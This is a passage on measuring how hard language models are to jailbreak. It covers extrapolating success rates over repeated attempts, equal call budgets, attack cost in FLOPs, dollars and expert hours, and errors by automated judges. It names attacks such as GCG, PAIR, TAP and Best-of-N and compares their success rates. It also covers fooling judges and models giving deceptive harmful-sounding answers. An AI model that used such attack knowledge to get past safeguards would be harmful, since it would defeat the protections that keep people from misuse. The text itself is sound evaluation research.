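They tested the Beta method on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true *p*, had an average error of 12.04 points because it assumes that a request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts will never succeed. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the Beta method 89.4%, while the true figure was 92.6%.

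A less careful approach is to plot the success rate on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through the points. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that such lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Ordinary line fitting ignores that the points are not independent, since they all come from the same attempts, and that some are much noisier than others.

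The early points may also follow a different trend from the later ones. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after K attempts is 0.9/K + 0.1/K^0.1. The first term dominates early on, and the share falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten. Extending a straight line through those two points on log-log axes gives 0.08% after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 4%, about fifty times as high, because by then the slowly falling second term makes up almost all of the share.

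Extrapolation is also unreliable when some requests may be impossible to break. In the 100-request example, extending a line through the success rates at 10 and 100 attempts, plotted in the logarithmic form that Hughes and colleagues used, gives a prediction of 15% at 1,000 attempts and 25% at 10,000, but the true rate never exceeds 10%. This mistake is hard to detect from the data up to 100 attempts. A request with *p* = 0.5% has a 61% chance of surviving 100 attempts, in which case it looks just like a request with *p* = 0, even though it will almost certainly break within 1,000.

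A Beta distribution doesn't solve this problem because it has no separate group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) added such a group for an attack that failed all 100 attempts on a large share of requests. The curve still fitted badly, because the attack succeeded on nearly every attempt for some of the remaining requests and only rarely for others.

A power law fitted to early attempts may also underestimate later success. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only approximate and that the exponent *b* slowly increases with the number of attempts. His alternative model, fitted to at most 100 altered versions per request, predicted results at 10,000 for small open models. He also points out that any finite list of requests has a hardest one. If that request can be broken at all, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially,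 so a sudden acceleration may reflect the length of the list more than the model's robustness.

All of these methods assume that *p* stays fixed and that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use earlier responses to improve later attempts. Feng and colleagues note that a fitted curve applies only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. If none of these changes, there is some evidence to support predictions at ten times the measured number of attempts. There is much less evidence for predictions at thousands of times that number. Kazdan and colleagues could check their predictions only up to 10,000 attempts, and they note that major AI companies need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond that.

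### Giving every attack the same budget

Different attacks gain different amounts from extra attempts, so the choice of K can decide which attack looks strongest. Feng and colleagues found that random changes to letters succeeded less often against GPT-4.1-mini than a trained attack model did on the first attempt, but more often within 15 attempts.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that gives every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target model. Each response counts as one call, even if several arrive together. Testing on a request stops at the first success or when the budget runs out. The protocol reports ASR@B for every budget B up to the maximum, along with the average number of calls used. If an attack with a budget of 100 calls per request succeeds on call 2 for one request, on call 10 for another and never for a third, ASR@100 is 67% and the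 average is 37.3 calls.

The researchers chose calls to the target because every attack needs them and testers can count them even when a company keeps its model's workings secret. Real attackers also face limits on these calls because companies restrict how fast users can send requests and may suspend accounts that send suspicious ones.

He et al. used the protocol to test 11 attacks on five models. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared Best-of-N, which makes random alterations to the request, with TAP, which uses a second language model to search for better wording. TAP had the higher success rate after 5 calls (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N had the higher rate after 100 (96.0% to 91.5%). TAP is therefore the greater concern for a developer that reliably blocks accounts after a handful of suspicious messages, while Best-of-N is at least as great a concern for one that lets attackers keep trying.

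The ranking of attacks depends on the model as well as the number of calls allowed. On GPT-4o, TAP still led Best-of-N after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. Averaged over all five models, however, Best-of-N reached 81.3% and beat six of the seven attacks that used a second language model. The reputation of elaborate methods may therefore come partly from comparisons in which they had more attempts than simpler ones.

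Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can take different amounts of effort. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate, 98.7%, and needed only 3.9 target calls per request, but it made many calls to its own helper model before sending anything to the target. For this reason, He and colleagues count the helper calls separately instead of adding them to the budget.

### What a report needs to disclose

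Readers can use a best-of-K rate only if they know K and what counted as an attempt. "Ten attempts" could mean ten responses to one altered version of a request, or one response to each of ten versions. If half of all possible versions always work and the other half never do, the first approach succeeds 50% of the time and the second 99.9%. Biroli's model therefore keeps the number of versions separate from the number of responses per version.

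Testers also need to report the temperature and other sampling settings, since these can change the best-of-K rate while the one-attempt rate stays the same. They should say whether the attack used earlier responses to shape later attempts and how they chose the response that the judge graded. The judge's false positives matter more as K grows, because one is enough for a request to count as broken.

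Developers differ in how much they publish about the effect of repeated attempts. In 2026, VentureBeat compared their documents on prompt injection and found that Anthropic gave attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and neither Google nor Meta showed how the rate rose with more attempts.

If testers publish the outcome of every attempt, as the previous section suggested, readers can work out best-of-K rates for themselves. For a request with *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated chance of a break within any smaller number K is

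1 − C(*n* − *s*, K) / C(*n*, K)

where C(*n*, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from *n*. The formula gives the share of those choices that include at least one success. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for K = 10 is 27%. Averaging over requests then gives ASR@K, so readers can compare two studies at the same K even if their authors chose different ones. If the testers stopped at the first success, they should publish the attempt on which it came, and ASR@K is then the share of requests that broke by attempt K. Neither calculation works for a K larger than the number of attempts the testers allowed.

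## Measuring the attacker's effort in computation, money and time

A count of attempts doesn't reflect that some take far more computation than others. The work factor, an older measure from computer security, accounts for such differences because it measures the effort an attacker needs to break a system.

A three-digit bicycle lock has 1,000 combinations. A thief who tries them in order needs about 500 attempts on average, or 42 minutes at five seconds each. A fourth digit raises the average to about seven hours. A patient enough thief can open either lock, but many thieves would give up on the four-digit one.

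The work factor depends on the best method available. A fourth digit on a combination lock adds very little if a thief can feel the right digits through the mechanism in a minute. Nobody knows the best method for attacking a language model, so the easiest attack testers have found gives only an upper limit on the true work factor. Someone may later find an easier one.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. In its example, an attacker asks two models to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If the attacker may make ten attempts, the success rate is 100% for both models, although the second took ten times the effort.

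### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations a computer performs when it runs a model. The number of operations doesn't depend on the hardware, and anyone who knows which hardware was used can convert that number into hours, energy or dollars.

Each step of an attack consists of one attempt and the judge's verdict on it. Running a model with *N* parameters over *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a 250-token response, that is 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 TFLOPs. The judge is also a language model, so its computation counts too, as does that of any model the attack uses to rewrite requests. GCG, the gradient-based attack described in the previous section, needs far more computation because each step runs the target model on 128 candidate versions of the request.

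The attack on a request stops at the first success or when it runs out of steps. Suppose each step against the homework tutor takes 10 TFLOPs. The attack gets the answer to one question on step 1 and to another on step 3, but never gets the answer to a third question.

| Steps allowed | Average computation per question | Questions broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 TFLOPs | 33% |
| 2 | 16.7 TFLOPs | 33% |
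| 3 | 23.3 TFLOPs | 67% |
| 4 | 26.7 TFLOPs | 67% |

The risk-compute curve plots the last column against the middle one. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise it with two numbers. One is the computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%, here 23.3 TFLOPs. If the rate never reaches 50%, they record this number as infinite.

The other number is average efficiency, which is higher when an attack achieves more per unit of computation. The paper's formula divides the area under the curve by the largest average computation, which gives the curve's average height. But the published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they must have been divided by computation a second time.

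Average efficiency can distinguish between attacks that both fail to reach 50%. For example, neither GCG nor PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request, reached 50% against one model, but PAIR's average efficiency was seven times GCG's.

### Model size, safety training and the cheapest attack

The study covered ten open models from three families and three kinds of attack (fixed templates, PAIR and GCG). It used 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, both public benchmarks. Each combination ran with ten random seeds and up to ten steps per request. The model rankings on the two benchmarks agreed closely.

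The table compares the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5 on HarmBench, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Attack | Success rate, 0.5B | Success rate, 7B | TFLOPs for 50%, 0.5B | TFLOPs for 50%, 7B | Increase in TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 99% | 94% | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| GCG | 99% | 73% | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |

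Template attacks succeed almost as often against the larger model as against the smaller one. But reaching a 50% success rate takes nearly three times as much computation against the larger model, and with GCG it takes 20 times as much.

Part of this increase arises because each step takes more computation on a larger model. By the paper's formulas, a GCG step takes about 45 TFLOPs on the smaller model and 220 on the larger one. That accounts for a factor of about five, and only the remaining factor of four would come from needing more steps. The absolute values may also be unreliable, because the 20.0 TFLOPs reported for the smaller model is less than the formulas give for a single step.

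An attacker can choose between methods, so the one that needs the least computation determines the work factor. For the 7B model, that is the template attack, at 22.8 TFLOPs. The 20-fold increase for GCG offers little protection against an attacker who can use templates instead.

Extra safety training had a similarly limited effect on another model, Qwen3-4B. It cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training didn't help against GCG because it used attacks written in natural language, which GCG's strings look nothing like. Templates remained the cheapest attack, and their cost rose by only 16%.

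Later training can also reduce the computation needed to break a model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. Templates needed 52.4 TFLOPs to reach 50% after the stage in which the model learned from example responses, but only 25.7 after two further stages. Developers usually release the final version.

These results come from short attacks on small models. GCG never reached 50%, but it ran for only ten steps, whereas the comparison by Huang and colleagues in the previous section allowed 500. Even the attacks that needed more computation were fairly quick. A GCG run on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics card, or roughly one to three minutes per request.

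GCG also needs the model's parameters, which companies usually keep secret. An attacker can get around this by developing the attack on an open model and using it on a closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by transferring GCG attacks from a small Qwen model to a larger one. The transferred attacks succeeded on 15% of requests, and running more steps hardly raised that rate.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

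Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* how FAR.AI arrived at the dollar prices mentioned earlier. They collected 67 attack techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer wrote another 500.

The researchers tested each combination in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They began with eight requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full set of 72. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to succeed on at least 75% of the full set.

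| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

The average cost per universal jailbreak is the total spent on the search divided by the number found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each implies a total of about $3,650. The average covers use of the models but not the researchers' time or the cost of building the toolkit, so Timm and colleagues treat it as a way to compare models rather than as an absolute price.

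These results contradict the claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every domain. The $58 average included jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Timm and colleagues also calculate a second price, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops after finding it. This attacker tries combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, and drops any that succeed on fewer than four. The rest face a longer test of 103 requests in total. The price is roughly

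cost per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of combinations pass the short test, and 2% pass both tests. The average combination takes 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, and the attacker expects to try 50 combinations. The expected cost is $17.50.

The researchers then raise their estimate of the attacker's effort if the working combinations are near-duplicates of one another. This seems unjustified for this attacker, because if 2% of the combinations work, finding one at random takes about 50 draws whether or not the working ones resemble each other. Near-duplicates matter more to a developer, who may be able to block them all with one fix.

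The results depend on how cost is measured. On the average-cost measure, Grok 4.5 was weakest in the cyber domain, where it cost $24 to break. On the second measure, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains in which the model broke, at $206, and chemical was the cheapest, at $102. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $278 to break on the average-cost measure and between $307 and $581 per domain on the second. Grok 4.5 was cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro on both measures.

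### What it means that a model held

The minimum price of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is an estimate, not an amount that anyone spent. It is based on how common universal jailbreaks could be even though the search found none. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, 1,000 random draws would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The true share is therefore probably below 0.3%, which means an attacker drawing at random would need more than 330 draws on average to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives the minimum expected price.

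Timm and colleagues make the stronger claim that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. But their calculation gives a lower bound only on the average cost of searching this collection of combinations. A lucky attacker could succeed on the first draw, and one with a different method might pay much less.

The same $14,200 appears for Grok 4.5 in biology and for Claude Fable 5 in every domain, so it reflects the limits of the test more than the strength of a particular model. It also affects the claim that prices varied by more than a hundredfold, because on the second measure $14,200 is between 69 and 139 times the price of breaking Grok 4.5, depending on the domain. $14,200 is a minimum, so the true gap could be larger.

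Errors by the automated judge may have hidden some jailbreaks. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human readers and found that it had missed 24% of the successful responses overall and 33% in biology. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% overall, barely above the threshold, and 67% in biology, below it. These errors may therefore partly explain why no universal jailbreaks were found in biology. But the judge can't have missed the same share for every attack, because it found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3.

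Such errors probably don't explain the results for the strongest models. Human readers checked 100 responses from each of two earlier models by the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attacks.

The results for GPT-5.5 also show how much the measured effort depends on the method. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain. But The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute had developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, so FAR.AI may have tested a repaired system, though the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

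### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort by the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. In the comparison mentioned earlier, this took 10 minutes for the older system and more than 7 hours for the newer one, though the attacks worked about equally well on both. For the newer system, the expert had to develop a new attack instead of using a publicly known one.

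With so few tests, luck could account for part of such a gap. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is the same in every minute and for both systems. The chance that the second system takes at least *r* times as long to break as the first is then 1/(1 + *r*). A fourfold gap would appear 20% of the time, but a 42-fold gap only about 2% of the time, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the Institute's result. The six hours for GPT-5.5, however, are too close to seven to show which system was harder to break, and the two times are also hard to compare because one test concerned cyber requests and the other biology.

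Effort also varies by type of misuse within a single system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of the Institute's work, reports five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. According to the Institute, this is partly because developers build some filters for only one type of misuse. Requests with few legitimate uses may also be easier to block without getting in the way of ordinary users. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind. The computation needed to break the safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B varied about fivefold between types of harm, with cybercrime at the low end and harassment at the high end.

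The Institute found only a weak correlation between how capable a model is and how often attacks on it succeed. It compared the success rates of attacks from a public contest with scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in success rates. The Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work developers put into their safeguards. The weak correlation doesn't establish that by itself, but it is evidence that robustness doesn't come automatically with capability. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that the filter monitoring it cannot.

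The Institute attributes the recent improvement partly to extra layers of protection. One of its examples is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations in real time. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The title of the paper that introduced them includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming".

Such a total is not comparable with the seven hours that one expert needed. If 300 people each spend 10 hours attacking a system and all fail, they have spent 3,000 hours in total, but none of them could have found an attack that takes one person 40 hours to develop. Many of them may also have tried the same ideas. Opening a test to the public brings in people with different ideas, but they may give up early if a prize looks out of reach.

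Hours without a break also leave out the cost to ordinary users, so testers still need to report a false-refusal rate.

### Skill, automation and shared attacks

The effort needed to break a model depends on who is attacking it. In FAR.AI's test, 77% of the combinations an expert chose were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of random combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's combinations were therefore about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ratios reflect one expert's choices, and another expert might have done much better or worse.

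A work factor given in hours is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker's skill. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own testers, and most of the testers in Gray Swan's totals never broke any model.

Measures of effort can also go out of date. FAR.AI's toolkit combined techniques automatically, and PAIR uses a language model to rewrite prompts. As AI systems take over more of the work, a figure based on human experts will increasingly overstate the effort required. A figure in FLOPs lasts longer, because the same attack always takes the same number of operations. But the price of those operations may fall, and someone may invent an attack that needs fewer operations.

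Sharing reduces the effort further. If finding an attack costs *F*, using it costs *u* each time, and people use it *n* times in all, the average cost per use is

*F*/*n* + *u*

If an attack took seven hours to find and people use it 1,000 times, the search adds only about 25 seconds per use. The effort spent finding an attack is therefore a poor measure of the effort needed by someone who can copy it. Ferreira reports that the Frontier Model Forum's proposed grades for jailbreaks include how easy an attack is to deploy, which partly addresses this problem.

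How often people can use a shared attack depends on how long it keeps working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. If a developer blocks the seven-hour attack after ten uses, the effort still averages 42 minutes per use. The developer of an open-weight model can't block attacks on copies that people have already downloaded, because it doesn't control those copies.

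### Deterrence and delay

Ehghaghi and colleagues accept that a determined attacker may eventually succeed. They argue that real attackers have limited resources and will attack only if the result is worth the effort. Developers could therefore protect a model by making attacks take more effort, in addition to making them fail more often. For example, a pupil won't spend seven hours getting one homework answer out of an AI tutor. A long attack also gives the company running the tutor more time to notice the account and ban it.

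This argument is weaker for attackers who have more money or expect to gain more. A price of $14,200 would stop many individuals, but it is small for a government or a well-funded criminal group. Attackers can also switch to another model. If Grok 4.5 can give the same help as Claude Fable 5, raising the price of breaking Claude Fable 5 does little to stop them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore argues that overall security depends greatly on the least secure leading model that attackers can access.

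The UK AI Security Institute makes the more limited claim that strong safeguards can delay when dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can strengthen regulation and society can prepare for misuse.

In December 2025, the Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind proprietary ones, and noted that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open model's training to refuse. If open models keep pace, even a proprietary model's safeguard that nobody breaks may delay access to a dangerous capability by less than a year.

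## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A person or a program has to read each response and decide whether the attack worked. Suppose the homework tutor replies to question 4 with "Try dividing both sides by three." Teachers might disagree about whether this gives the answer away or is a good hint. Large tests produce far more responses than people can read, so testers usually leave the decision to a program. The program may search for stock phrases of refusal, or it may be another language model that reads the request and the response and judges whether the attack worked.

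If the question is whether a response breaks a company's policy, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest treating an expert's ruling on that policy as the true criterion, which the judge only approximates. Many studies never state their criterion, so a claim that the judge is 90% accurate has no clear meaning, because a correct verdict hasn't been defined.

### Two kinds of error

A judge can miss a successful attack, or it can count a failed attack as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly successful attempts that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly failed attempts that it counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, then on average

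measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two systems. Attacks succeed half the time on each, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, which is possible only with the error rates in this table.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
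| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of the successful attacks on system A and raises more false alarms on system B. A reader who saw only the bottom row would think system A was safer, and couldn't detect the problem from the judge's overall accuracy.

A judge can be less accurate on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, had an unusual way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for compliance. The same judges rarely made that mistake with other models. Language models used as judges also tend to favour their own writing. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to the request, which may make the model ramble in a way that a judge mistakes for a harmful answer. Huang and colleagues found that their judge had flagged responses containing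 only special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker, and had to filter those out.

### Recovering the true rate

Anyone who knows both error rates can undo their effect. The formula for the measured rate rearranges to

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for system B and (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for system A. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test.

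To use this correction, testers estimate the TPR and FPR by having people label a sample of responses according to the true criterion. The sample has to come from the same model and attack as the rate being corrected. Applying system A's error rates to system B would give a corrected rate of 73%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 60%.

The TPR also has to be well above the FPR. If the two are equal, the judge flags failed attacks at the same rate as successful ones, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If they differ by only 10 percentage points, the correction multiplies any chance error in the measured rate by ten.

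### Why strong defences are the hardest to measure

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. For a weak model with a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate is 46%, which is close enough for most purposes. For a strong model with a true rate of 1%, it is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 2.9%

The measured rate is nearly three times the true one, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are false alarms. If the developer then makes the model more robust and the true rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only to 2.1%, because the judge still counts some failed attacks as successes.

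The correction is also much less reliable here. Suppose the judge flagged 20 of 1,000 attempts that people labeled as failures. The FPR is then probably between 1% and 3%. The corrected success rate would be 2.1% with an FPR of 1% and slightly below zero with an FPR of 3%.

Having people read only the responses that the judge flags works better. In 1,000 attempts on the strong model, the judge flags about 29 responses, and a person who reads them finds about nine real successes. This removes the false alarms and gives a rate of 0.9%. That rate is a little low because the judge misses about one success in ten, and dividing by the TPR brings it to 1%. This method requires little reading for robust models, where the correction fails, because the judge flags few of their responses.

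A very low measured success rate also limits how high the judge's false positive rate can be. If the judge's true positive rate is at least as high as its false positive rate, the measured rate can't be lower than the false positive rate, except by chance. Gray Swan reports that 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, so its judging must have a false positive rate of about 0.3% or less on that model, though it could still be missing successful attacks.

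Repeated attempts make false alarms far more damaging. Under best-of-K scoring, one flagged response is enough for a request to count as broken. Take a model that never fails, a judge with an FPR of 1%, and 392 attempts per request, as in the study by Huang and colleagues. If the judge's errors are independent, the measured success rate is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

To keep this perfect model's score below 1%, the judge could raise no more than one false alarm in about 39,000 responses. This figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the judge's 1% false-alarm rate came entirely from one request in a hundred that it always misjudged, the score would stay at 1% however many attempts the testers made. Most tests probably fall between these extremes.

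Huang and colleagues' judge graded only the response that their scoring model picked. But they had trained both the same way, so when one misjudged a response, the other had a good chance of misjudging it too.

### How accurate current judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared the verdicts of four widely used judges with human labels on the kind of responses that attacks produce. Four open models received 100 requests from HarmBench, both as plain requests and with four attacks, including GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a response rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

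On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. On plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, for example, HarmBench's own judge was right only 45% of the time. Adjusting the threshold at which a judge flags a response didn't help much. On Llama's responses, another judge, JailJudge, scored a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where chance would be 50%.

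These results don't mean that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. To save labour, people labelled only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which any judge should find easy. Only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses, or 22%, were harmful according to the human labels. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently having swapped two percentages.)

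A judge that errs only on hard cases can still distort an attack's measured success rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals and the other 100 are hard cases, of which 22 are harmful. A judge that labels every refusal correctly and labels the rest at random, with even odds, is about 95% accurate overall, but it reports about 50 successes instead of 22.

Schwinn and colleagues correct for false positives by multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request in their set-up, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. Such mistakes may also partly explain the high success rates that He and colleagues measured for the same attack.

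Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms but does not add back the successes that the judge missed, so it can make an attack look weaker than it is. In the example with 1,000 responses, it turns the measured 5% into 1.1%, when the true rate is 2.2%. Precision measured on one model also can't be used to correct the results for another, because precision falls as the true success rate falls, even if the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same.

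A simple safeguard is to keep testing a request after the first flagged response. If each flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71% with five flagged responses and 92% with ten. But this also assumes that the judge's errors are independent, and a judge that misclassifies one response to a request may well misclassify the next.

Using several judges is of limited help because they share weaknesses, and a vote can't correct an error that all of them make. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. When every other judge had misread a response, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time. Voting did, however, protect against deliberate manipulation of the judge in Maloyan's experiment.

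The researchers also offer a set of 41 requests that raises judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70%. A test limited to those requests would be easier to score, but it would cover a different set of harms. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to judge than explicit violence, but a developer still needs to know whether its model will write propaganda.

Someone can also try to fool the judge on purpose. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested attacks on language models used as judges and found that resistance depended heavily on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions. None of the defences they tried was best on every measure. According to Schwinn and colleagues, some of these attacks could make a judge label every harmful response safe. An ordinary attacker has no reason to fool a tester's judge, but a contestant competing for a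 prize does. An automated search guided by the judge's scores can also fool the judge by accident.

### Requests that a model has no reason to refuse

An attack success rate can be wrong even when the judge classifies every response correctly, because some of the test's requests may be harmless. If 30 of 100 requests are harmless, and a model answers those and refuses the other 70, the measured success rate is 30% although no attack has worked. Correcting for the judge's error rates won't remove those 30 "successes", because the judge was right that the model complied.

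The doubtful requests in Chu and colleagues' study, such as the one about dating apps, probably had this effect. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that baseline rates, measured before any attack, were between 80% and 94% in some categories, including adult content and disclosing the use of AI. Rates that high are a good reason to reread the requests, which would take an afternoon for a test of 160.

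*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends that testers agree on what counts as a violation before they start, because defenders write much of the code that attackers want every day. It also recommends scoring the request separately from the response, so that a full answer to a harmless question doesn't count as a successful attack and a refusal to answer it counts as a failure. The three authors work for Scale AI, which sells such testing. On the company's 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time.

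### Complying is different from helping

The homework tutor might agree to answer question 4 but get the answer wrong, so that it complies without helping the pupil. Whether the attack succeeded depends on whether the criterion is compliance or useful help.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. An empty jailbreak gets past a model's refusal but yields little of use. The paper's benchmark, StrongREJECT, includes a judge that scores each response from 0 to 1 instead of giving a yes or no. The judge later became a common tool, and Schwinn and colleagues used a trained version as the fifth judge for selecting responses to label. Its low precision in their study shows that a judge designed with empty jailbreaks in mind can still flag many harmless responses. The comparison is slightly unfair, however, because the human labels measured something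 else. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to rate the model's willingness to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful.

Other studies found that many reported jailbreaks had produced invented or useless instructions, and that judges responded more to malicious-sounding language than to real harmful knowledge. Some models produce deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool the judge. A test of compliance counts such an answer as a successful attack, even though it gives the attacker nothing useful.

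Checking whether the model's help is real takes much more work than checking whether it complied. Someone has to run the code or know the chemistry, and for the most dangerous requests, few people are both qualified and permitted to do it. Oathout and colleagues suggest letting the model act as a coding agent and then asking security experts whether what it built is dangerous. A developer that wants to know whether its refusal training holds can reasonably measure compliance instead, since a model that gives wrong instructions today may have a successor that gives correct ones. However, compliance is a poor measure of how much harm an attacker could do.

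### Grading severity

A yes-or-no verdict also depends on the judge's threshold for success. Suppose people rate 100 responses on the five-point scale that Schwinn and colleagues used, and 80 get a 1 or 2, ten get a 3, six get a 4 and four get a 5. The success rate is 20% if partial compliance counts (a score of 3 or higher) and 4% if only full compliance does (a score of 5). Publishing all five counts would let readers choose their own threshold.

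The Frontier Model Forum's proposal, which Ferreira reported in November 2026, grades the jailbreak itself rather than a single response. Anthropic had published a similar draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which Mitchell reported on July 3 (*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, 2026). Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on an industry-wide version, according to Quartz (2026).

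Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
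- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, as with an empty jailbreak, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The capability gain score is lower if only some of the output works and it takes an expert to tell which.

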